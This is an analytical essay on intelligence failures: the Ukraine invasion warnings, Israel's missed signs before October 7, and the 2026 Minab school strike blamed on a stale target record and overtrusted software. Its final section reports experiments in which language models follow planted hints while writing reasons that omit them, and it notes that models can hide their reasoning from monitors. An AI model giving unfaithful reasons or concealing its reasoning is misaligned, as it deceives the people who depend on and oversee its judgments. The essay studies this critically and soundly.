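Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a procedure for disputes of this kind and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He worried that analysts settle on the explanation that seems most likely to them and then collect evidence that fits it, a habit known as confirmation bias. In his procedure, called analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts first write down every plausible explanation. They then list the evidence, including arguments and anything that should have happened but hasn't, and check each item against every explanation before moving to the next.

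Analysts disregard any evidence that is equally consistent with every explanation. They then try to disprove each explanation and favour the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Before reporting, they check whether the result depends on one or two items that could be false or planted. They also report the lower-ranked explanations and list future events that would change the ranking.

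Applied to what Western governments knew or claimed a few days before the invasion, the table might look like this:

| Evidence or argument | Invasion | Coercive bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 troops with armour near Ukraine | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Russian demands that NATO pull back its forces | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Reported blood supplies near the border | Fits | Fits poorly | Conflicts |
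| More troops arriving after an announced withdrawal | Fits | Fits poorly | Conflicts |
| Commanders reportedly ordered to proceed | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Invasion would cost Russia more than it could gain | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |

The row for the troops drops out, though the troops had dominated the news for months. The choice between invasion and bluff then depends mainly on the orders and the cost. The cost entry relies on a view of how Putin would reason, so an analyst making Heuer's final check would ask whether he expected a cheap war. If he did, the entry changes to "fits", and nothing in the table counts against invasion.

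A table like this has no row for the base rate. "Fits poorly" could mean a probability of 0.3 or 0.03. Three rows could also come from one intercepted telephone, and an analyst who counts the conflicts in the table would then count the same source three times.

The experimental evidence for the technique is poor. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people with no experience of intelligence analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in the technique with untrained colleagues on a made-up problem with a calculable answer. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*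 (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that trained analysts skipped some steps and that the technique might increase inconsistency and error. The 2018 and 2019 papers seem to have studied the same 50 analysts, so they are closer to one test than two.

Simple arithmetic helped more. When Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combined several analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%.

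Defenders of the technique can fairly reply that these experiments supplied the hypotheses, while in real cases the hard part is often thinking of the right one. The table for Ukraine is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree, and deriving a probability from it would be a mistake.

### The plan Israel already had

Before the Hamas attack, Israel had a copy of the enemy's plan, which warning analysts seldom get. Its military called the plan "Jericho Wall". Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, a pan-Arab newspaper, reports that information about a scheme to break through the Gaza Division's defences was arriving from 2016 and 2017. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Israel uncovered a fairly conceptual version of the plan in 2018 and a more detailed one in May 2022. It described a mass assault above ground on bases and communities near Gaza.

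Most senior officers who discussed the plan took it as a guide to the forces Hamas wanted to build. This wasn't absurd, since armies write many plans they never carry out. But Hamas was also rehearsing the capture of bases and communities. Two or three fairly junior members of Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Shortly before the attack, one of them, known as "V", warned her superiors that the plan was "no longer a plan only on paper", in an email quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute. A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

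Some of the senior officers who reviewed Hamas's attack plan in its last year didn't know that its core dated from 2018. A plan refined over five years is better evidence of intention than one written last month, so these officers were missing the history that made the plan alarming. Herzi Halevi, the Israeli military's chief of staff from January 2023, had never heard of it. Southern Command's worst case for a surprise attack was several dozen attackers using up to eight entry points, but DW reports that Hamas had more than 60 attack routes.

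All this rested on a belief that Hamas was deterred. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) traces that belief to the war of May 2021, after which the military thought it had dealt with the threat from tunnels. The military's inquiry concluded that Hamas had come out of that war more confident. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) explains that the inquiry drew on captured documents and the interrogation of prisoners, so analysts in 2021 had much less evidence. But they could have noticed that a group waiting to attack was as likely to show restraint as one that was deterred. The inquiry found that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

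People in Israel, like those in Paris, wrongly inferred that the enemy would not attack because the consequences for it would be too severe. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drafted the plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and destroy Hamas. An Israeli analyst who reasoned the same way would have agreed with him, but Saad's superiors disagreed and removed him from his post.

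In the weeks before the attack, the military set up "red teams" to challenge the prevailing assumption about deterrence. At the end of September 2023, the teams largely endorsed it.

### Five signs in one night

According to The Jerusalem Post, the head of Southern Command and the Gaza Division's intelligence officer learned at 9 p.m. on 6 October that Hamas was activating Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. For the next two and a half hours, intelligence officials reassured commanders that this had happened many times before. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, counted 45 cards and dismissed them because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier.

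Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* summarises the military's inquiry into that night. Besides the SIM cards, the signs included suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Officers found a plausible explanation for each sign. The week before, Israeli ministers had discussed killing Hamas leaders and the discussion had leaked, so Hamas might simply be nervous. The colonel quoted in Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) told his commander, "I detect that the other side has increased alertness, but I don't understand why."

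Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each of the five signs was twice as likely on the night before an attack as on an ordinary night. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by 2⁵ = 32. An officer who had put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 10,000 would raise it to about 0.3%, while one who had put it at 1 in 200 would raise it to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the belief in deterrence could keep an officer's estimate low even after all five signs had appeared.

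The officers had a reasonable answer to this arithmetic. If Hamas feared an assassination, that fear alone could explain all five signs, and multiplying them would be wrong. But then the officers needed a sign that such fear wouldn't explain. The SIM cards were a candidate, because men hiding from an air strike would have had little use for them. Fox News reports that Hamas fighters later used the cards to communicate inside Israel.

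The Shin Bet may also have treated preparations for a postponed attack as proof that such preparations were harmless. Ynetnews reports elsewhere that Hamas first planned its invasion for the Jewish High Holidays in autumn 2022, when it activated the earlier SIM cards. The inference depends on that date, and another Ynetnews account puts the cancelled attacks in the spring.

Commanders also found the quiet border reassuring, although a group planning a surprise attack would want it quiet too. There had been riots along the border on Fridays all summer, and now a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report.

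Nobody assembled the signs into a single assessment. An official quoted in JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* said no structured assessment existed "at any intelligence level", and several of the people who might have acted had only fragments. Commanders also held back warnings so that Hamas wouldn't discover how Israel was listening, although the inquiry found they could have improved readiness without exposing their sources. At 4:30 a.m. the Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies, and a small team went south. Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance later that day. The 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division received no alert, and 157 of them died in the fighting.

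### Where an intention can be overheard

The inquiries disagree a little about how much Israel could have known. According to Israel National News, the Turgeman committee, which reviewed the military's own investigations, concluded that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise. But the inquiry into the final night described the military as "deaf and blind". Both findings can be true, since Israel had excellent information about the plan but very little about the order to carry it out.

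For years Unit 8200 concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and deliberately did not monitor junior commanders. Senior leaders were probably the wrong people to watch for signs of a decision, because a careful leader can keep a secret among a few trusted people until he has to tell those who will do the fighting. The Americans may have learned of Putin's orders as they were passed down in this way, and Russia took months to prepare an army of that size. The number of Hamas operatives who knew of the attack grew from dozens to hundreds by Friday evening and to thousands overnight. Israel Hayom says most of the rank and file heard only at about 4 a.m., which would have left about two and a half hours to intercept a call.

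The only specific finding about AI in the Israeli case concerns these listeners. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre*, Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the military handled "Jericho Wall", said he was shocked that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace them. He wanted people who knew Arabic and the culture well enough to interpret what they heard. An accurate transcript of a farewell call to a fighter's family might not show that the call was unusual. But Numa didn't say that the software missed or mistranslated a warning, and better software could not have transcribed calls that nobody was collecting. The Israeli journalist Yossi Yehoshua, whom Krämer quotes, blames an addiction to intelligence from advanced technology. This broader charge of complacency doesn't identify any AI model that failed.

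Israel's military now wants to depend less on judging intentions. Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7* that it plans to base its readiness for surprise attacks on what an enemy can do, "even when deterrence and warnings fail". This makes sense at a fence that attackers can reach in minutes, where extra guards do little harm if no attack comes. Elsewhere, preparing this way is expensive, because an enemy is always capable of more than it will actually do. The same plans also call for "proactive offensive action" to stop threats from taking root, but a government can't sensibly choose which of its neighbours' capabilities to attack without some view of how they intend to use them.

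## The Minab school strike and an out-of-date target record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The United States seems to have been wrong about the building's purpose, a much simpler matter than the enemy intentions at issue in the disputes over Ukraine and Gaza. American records still classed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces.

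The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's own inquiry. It carries Bloomberg's reporting and relies on anonymous officials, who said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned in October to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while both houses of Congress were drafting provisions to force its release. The report had still not appeared at the start of December. Most claims about the cause are therefore allegations, and the report could overturn some of them.

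### From naval compound to school

In 2013 the school building and the IRGC base were part of one compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance to the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and says an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

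The attack came on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m., according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The article counts at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school. The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds.

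President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran and claimed that it also had Tomahawk missiles. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reports that, according to munitions experts, it does not. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

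NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded the school building "was the intended point of impact". This ruled out the possibility that the missiles had been aimed at the base next door and missed, so better guidance would not have prevented the strike on the school.

The death toll is less certain, partly because most of the figures originally came from Iranian officials. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, though the categories he listed add up to 155. Amnesty International also gives 156 and 120. According to Shalev, independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The UN mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes, one of which killed 22 people in another city, so its figure for Minab also seems to be 156.

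Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but news organisations disagree about whether that counts everyone killed or only the children. NHPR treats it as the total. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in all. In November Iran's Press TV reported 168 dead, including 123 children, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which suggests that 168 was the total all along. Newswav's headline gives 175. In March Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist who objected that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any of the figures.

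### What officials say went wrong

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the records from which American commands choose targets. Its main database, the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The agency is replacing it with an AI-assisted system called MARS (Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System), but is years behind schedule. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, under several layers of oversight. After that, the record may go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. At Minab, the record still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

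The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls, the pitch and the play markings were already there, so its age alone can't explain the mistake. Either somebody misread the picture or nobody compared it with the label. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that CNN's sources said much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the IRGC site, was more than ten years old. Both reports could be accurate, because a record can hold an old label beside a newer photograph.

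According to the Los Angeles Times, at least one American analyst noticed the change and in 2019 logged remarks about the site in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. CNN's own source similarly said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up changes to the compound, but that the finding never reached the main database or decision-makers. Both reports may describe the same note. If they are accurate, American intelligence had held information for almost seven years that would have spared the school.

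The most serious allegation, from CNN's sources, is that senior commanders bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software that showed when a record needed rechecking. Two of the sources told Cohen that the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the allegation. Analysts had been working through the old records before the war, but they started with mobile and more dangerous sites and hadn't reached many of the fixed ones. Checking missile launchers first makes sense because they can move within the hour, but a building's record can also go out of date if its use changes.

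Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. These teams help to compile "no strike" lists that include schools, according to Michigan Public (2026). Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, which the officials blamed partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to leave the team out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error. A team would probably have found the school if it had mapped the neighbourhood from new images, but not if it had started with the target database, which listed the site as a naval base.

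Analysts can also check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target before a commander relies on it, an optional step called target vetting. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't known whether anyone asked for vetting. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

The UN mission's account is hard to reconcile with the others. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it properly. If that is right, the old label was not the only reason for the strike, and updating it might not have prevented it. The mission said the failures went beyond negligence because the United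 States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

### The argument over Maven

The remaining allegation is that people trusted software to find the mistake. By February 2026, the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows detections and other intelligence on one screen, was central to American targeting. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day of the attack on Iran. Before the attack, staff took several minutes to do much of the work of listing targets and matching each one to the operation's aims, which had taken hours in earlier wars.

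The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

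In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders blame people for the strike. They say the IRGC compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one planners select in advance, and was probably on a list the United States had built over decades. Military lawyers examine this list, and human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. They say AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. These leaders were describing the normal process, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg say it was rushed this time.

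Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, also puts the responsibility on the command. He said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He described targeting as a profession that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Much of this argument is about what "AI" refers to. None of the accounts describes an image detector mistaking the school for a barracks, so Maven's error rates on tanks are not relevant. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't establish that it picked the school. Cooper has said that people made the final decisions about what to attack. The best-supported charge against the software is that it let a small staff process far more targets than they could check, and that some of them thought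 it was doing the checking. That charge is consistent with the former leaders' view that people made the mistake. It is also consistent with Palantir's denial, because the company could be right about its contract even if its customers misunderstood what they had bought.

Maven's logs might show whether anyone opened the source images for the Minab record, how long each reviewer spent on it, and whether the screen displayed the date of the classification.

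Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but nobody has said how many they missed. The tools also give staff a much better reason to believe that Maven checks for stale data, so staff may be even less likely to question intelligence that contains an error the tools missed.

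### A correct ranking of a false record

An explainable model probably wouldn't have prevented the strike. Suppose a program ranks potential targets by how much destroying them would help to paralyse the IRGC's navy. It uses a record that wrongly classes a school in Minab as an IRGC naval facility, so it places the school near the top. If an officer asks for its reasons, it lists the owner, the function and the position near the Strait of Hormuz. These are the actual reasons for the ranking, and they match the record, so reading them would make the officer more confident in the target without revealing the error.

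An explanation of this kind traces the output back to the inputs and stops there. The officer also needed the provenance of each input, roughly as follows:

- classification as a naval facility: based on an image from 2013
- newest image on file: 2019, not compared with the classification
- notes from other systems: one, from 2019, recording changes to the site

The entries are illustrative, since the Pentagon hasn't released the record. An officer could read them in ten seconds without knowing how the program computes a rank.

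Old records also become wrong at a rate that has nothing to do with the quality of the model. If a military building has a probability *c* of passing into civilian use in any one year, the chance that this has happened after *t* years is

$$1-(1-c)^t$$

If *c* is 0.1%, an invented figure, a label that was correct when someone entered it has a 0.1% chance of being wrong after one year and about a 1% chance after ten. Even if the program that ranks the targets makes no errors, a list with 600 ten-year-old labels and 400 one-year-old labels will contain about six civilian buildings, nearly all of them among the older labels.

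This arithmetic may help explain why commanders found the warnings easy to bypass. If each of the 600 old records carries an alert, an officer who dismisses one alert has a 99% chance of being right, but one who dismisses all 600 can expect to approve attacks on six civilian buildings. A commander therefore needs to know the total number of alerts, which the individual alerts don't show.

Adding reviewers does little if they all read the same record. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that confidence in the military classification stayed high as the target passed intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If six reviewers each had an independent, even chance of noticing the error, they would all miss it less than 2% of the time, but they could easily all miss it if they took the classification from the same screen. Agreement among reviewers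 who rely on the same record isn't corroboration, though the last person to review the target may have felt that it was.

### Checks that look outside the record

An age limit on imagery is the most obvious remedy. The software would hold back any target whose newest image was more than, for example, a year old until an analyst had compared a new image with the label. The limit has to apply to the date of the image, not the date of the last review, because staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times and never updated the database. The record could therefore have shown a recent review and still been wrong. The comparison matters as much as the new image, since an image from 2019 would have revealed the error to anyone who compared it with the label.

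If a comparison takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for each of 20 analysts. A shortage of images is unlikely to be the obstacle for fixed sites, because companies already deliver 50,000 images a week to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

A building can change hands without looking any different in a new image, and the only evidence may be a note in somebody's files. In the second check, an analyst therefore searches every available system for the target's coordinates and looks for anything that conflicts with the classification, much as Heuer wanted analysts to look for evidence against a hypothesis. At Minab this search would have found the 2019 note, provided that it covered the tool where the note was stored.

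That proviso is hard to meet because at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, according to The Decoder, and connecting old systems with different secrecy rules takes years. It would be easier to send the coordinates to whoever runs each tool and ask for matches. This would show a secret target list to more people, which planners would not like a few days before a surprise attack, but they could hide the real targets among several thousand other coordinates.

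Public maps are the easiest source to use. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target lists with services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person. These maps are incomplete, and an adversary can label a barracks as a school, so a conflict should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal. In the list with six civilian buildings, suppose that the map correctly labels four of them, and that the software also wrongly flags 5% of the real military sites because they have a clinic or a nursery next door. The software then flags about 54 sites, only four of them correctly. That precision would be very poor for a list of targets, but it is acceptable here because each false alarm takes perhaps half an hour to check. Reviewing all 54 would take about 27 hours and would remove four civilian buildings from the list.

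The three checks are of little use if people can ignore their results. CNN's account suggests that the Pentagon already had alerts but no hard stop. A hard stop keeps an expired record off a strike list until an officer enters the date of new evidence or signs an override and gives a reason. Hurried officers may sign overrides in bulk, just as some Maven users clicked "Accept" on one detection after another. The system should show the commander who approves the list how many overrides it contains, because it is harder to approve a list knowing that 400 of its targets rest on expired data than to dismiss one alert.

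### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That is too little time to check a building's history, but the Minab building was a fixed site whose record was years old, so it could have been checked well before the first launch. The time pressure came during planning. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, according to The New Indian Express, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

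On the invented figures above, checking new imagery and public maps would have taken about 200 hours, or one long day for 20 analysts. Searching for contrary records would have added to that. The workload was manageable, but it would have taken time from the analysts' other work, which presumably included finding mobile launchers.

A hard stop doesn't have to delay the entire attack. If 50 of 1,000 targets were still unresolved when the war began, the other 950 could go ahead and the 50 could wait. Those buildings would still be there later, although the people and equipment inside might not. This matters because the best argument against the checks is that a delay would lose the advantage of surprise. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a missile that survives the first day may kill people on the second. Delaying the entire attack over a few doubtful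 buildings could therefore have led to more deaths than it prevented.

This argument for checking becomes weaker as the number of expired records grows. If most of the records on the list were more than ten years old, as CNN's sources imply for much of the intelligence, a hard stop might have held back hundreds of targets. A president who had demanded an overwhelming attack would have had to choose between a smaller attack on the first day, a later start and a known risk of hitting civilians. Some commanders might still have chosen the risk. But the law of war requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target, and it would be hard to argue that they could not feasibly have looked at a recent photograph of a fixed building.

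Other labels from the same years may also be wrong, so anyone still choosing targets in Iran urgently needed the lessons of Minab. After a strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages, and DIA analysts usually do the last, reviewing all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. According to Cohen, the first two stages were finished within a week and indicated that the US was responsible, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. Sources said Centcom had also "locked down" the interviews with the people involved in the strike, letting only a handful of officers read them. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. That inquiry reached Centcom in April, and American forces were attacking Iran again in July.

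## Language models that write reasons for their readings

The invented program in the Minab example listed its actual reasons for ranking the school as a target, but the record it used was faulty. A language model adds another difficulty because it can write convincing reasons that had little to do with its answer.

The best-known example of such a model interpreting military intelligence comes from a 2023 sales video for Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), software that connects language models to an organisation's own data. Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* describes an operator who monitors eastern Europe and gets an alert that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. The operator asks a chatbot what the units might be. According to NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, the chatbot answers that they are possibly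 an armoured battalion, judging by the pattern of equipment. The operator sends a Reaper drone for a closer look, and it finds a T-80 tank. The chatbot then produces three ways to attack (an F-16, long-range artillery or Javelin missiles), and the software sends them up the chain of command.

The drone confirmed that there was one tank, not a battalion, and nobody in the video asks what the tank is doing there. The commander then sees a list of options and is left to choose only the weapon.

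### Demonstrations, trials and real use

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the workflow in the video "notional" and says that it illustrated capabilities Palantir was still planning. The video showed small open-source models, which today's models have long surpassed. In a 2025 demonstration, Claude wrote an intelligence report on Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone strike. Demonstrations like these show what users can ask the software for, but not how often its answers are right.

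Small Wars Journal describes a trial somewhere between a demonstration and real use. A language model in Palantir's Vantage software drafted a template of the enemy's likely situation, a list of high-value targets and a list of intelligence gaps. The model worked only from the intelligence annex, the base order and relevant doctrine, so the trial can't show how it would handle contradictory reports arriving during a battle.

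There is good evidence that American forces have used language models in operations. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon and other agencies had "extensively deployed" Claude, including for intelligence analysis. People familiar with the technology told the BBC, in a report that appears in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that data from the Maven Smart System went into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and that officials often used it to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting, also mentions possible targets and intelligence summaries. Gioino (2026) refers to reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the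 January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, though CSIS adds only that Claude ran through an unspecified Palantir system. According to The Cipher Brief, the CIA has its own chatbot, OSIRIS, which summarises open-source material.

None of these accounts includes an error rate or a real assessment with the model's reasons attached. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. An error rate would be hardest to measure for that task.

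It isn't clear which model Maven was using for much of 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing its models. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). But in early October the BBC's sources said people had still been using Claude the week before, including through Maven. If the record of an assessment from that summer doesn't name the model that wrote it, an analyst can't look up how that model performs in tests. Michael said Maven's users now have versions of ChatGPT and Grok, and any confidence they gained from checking Claude's work doesn't carry over to those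 models.

### Why fluent reasons can be the wrong ones

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process. It generates the reasons for its readings in the same way. Its training rewarded text that people found helpful or that ended in a correct answer, and a false account of how the model reached its answer can meet both criteria.

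If a user asks "why?" after the model has answered, the model writes an explanation that fits an answer already on the page. Many newer models, which developers call reasoning models, write out their working first. This working can affect the answer, but it needn't be the only thing that does. Let *e* be the evidence in the file, *r* the written working and *y* the answer:

$$P(y\mid e)=\sum_r P(r\mid e)\,P(y\mid e,r)$$

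The last term contains both *e* and *r* because the model still has access to the whole file when it writes the answer. If replacing the working with different working leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, the answer did not depend on the original working. Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the working short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

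A model's stated reasons are faithful if they are the ones that produced its answer. They can be unfaithful when the answer is right and faithful when it is wrong.

### Experiments with planted hints

Experimenters can test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by adding a cue to the prompt that could influence its answer, then checking whether the reasons mention it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported such a test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now obsolete. Some prompts contained worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, while others included the user's guess. The models followed these cues and wrote plausible arguments for wrong answers. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but only one of the 426 explanations reviewed mentioned the cue.

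Reasoning models write at length before answering, but this working can omit what changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested two of these models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Working that left out the hint was longer on average than working that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a model has disclosed its reasons.

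*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the hinted runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

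A rate of 40% means that the model left out one particular influence in 60% of the cases where that influence mattered, not that 60% of its reasons are false. The rate also depends on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small gaps between models or studies mean little. The models were also tested on exam questions with four options, which are very different from an intelligence file.

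Even so, the kinds of hint that the models acknowledged least often should worry an analyst. They acknowledged hints to stay consistent with an earlier answer in only 35.5% of cases, and hints to agree with someone's opinion in 53.9%. Intelligence files contain many hints of both kinds, such as yesterday's assessment or a note of the colonel's opinion.

Suppose a file contains the colonel's opinion, and such opinions change the model's answer 29% of the time. The model mentions the opinion in 54% of those cases and never mentions it otherwise. If its reasons leave out the colonel, the probability that his opinion changed the answer is

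$$\frac{0.29\times0.46}{0.29\times0.46+0.71}\approx0.16$$

The omission is therefore somewhat reassuring, since the probability was 29% before anyone read the reasons, but it doesn't rule the colonel out. Other experiments suggest that models can also hide their reasoning from people who monitor it.

### Opening the reports on the battalion

*Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for intelligence analysts, argues that they can evaluate the outputs of AI tools competently without knowing how to build one. The battalion makes a good exercise. Suppose that a language model has read an alert headed "possible attack force" and four reports, and has written:

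"The 4th Tank Battalion has probably moved into the wood by rail this week and is preparing to attack. The 31 tanks match a battalion's strength (report 1), an intercepted call sign belongs to this unit (report 2), a video shows the tanks arriving by train (report 3), and fuel lorries indicate an imminent advance (report 4)."

The analyst first opens each report and marks which claims somebody observed and which the model inferred.

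| Claim | What the cited report contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 tanks are in the wood | 31 boxes from an image detector | Observed, subject to the detector's errors |
| They came by rail this week | An undated video of vehicles under canvas on a train | Inferred |
| They are the 4th Tank Battalion | A call sign heard four months ago | Inferred |
| They are preparing to attack | Fuel lorries beside the wood | Inferred |

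All four cited reports exist. But the model added the word "tanks" to its claim about the train, the intercept shows only where the battalion was in spring, and the fuel could also be for an exercise. The remaining evidence is the 31 boxes that a detector drew on an image of a wood.

Errors of this sort were common in early systems. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four AI search engines and found that only about three-quarters of the citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Current models probably do much better, but if each of 12 citations has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is still a 46% chance that at least one is. Spot checks are unreliable, because an analyst who opens three of the 12 at random will miss a single bad citation three times out of four.

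Opening the citations can't reveal a report that the model ignored, so the analyst also has to search the file for anything that doesn't fit the model's reading. Opening them also can't show whether the cited reports influenced the answer. To test that, the analyst has to change the file and see whether the answer changes.

### Taking one item away

The analyst asks the model to choose between a battalion, a smaller unit and a storage site, and runs the question 100 times on each version of the file. Invented results might look like this:

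- whole file: "battalion" in 80 runs
- without the intercept: 78
- without the tank count: 40
- without the alert's heading: 55

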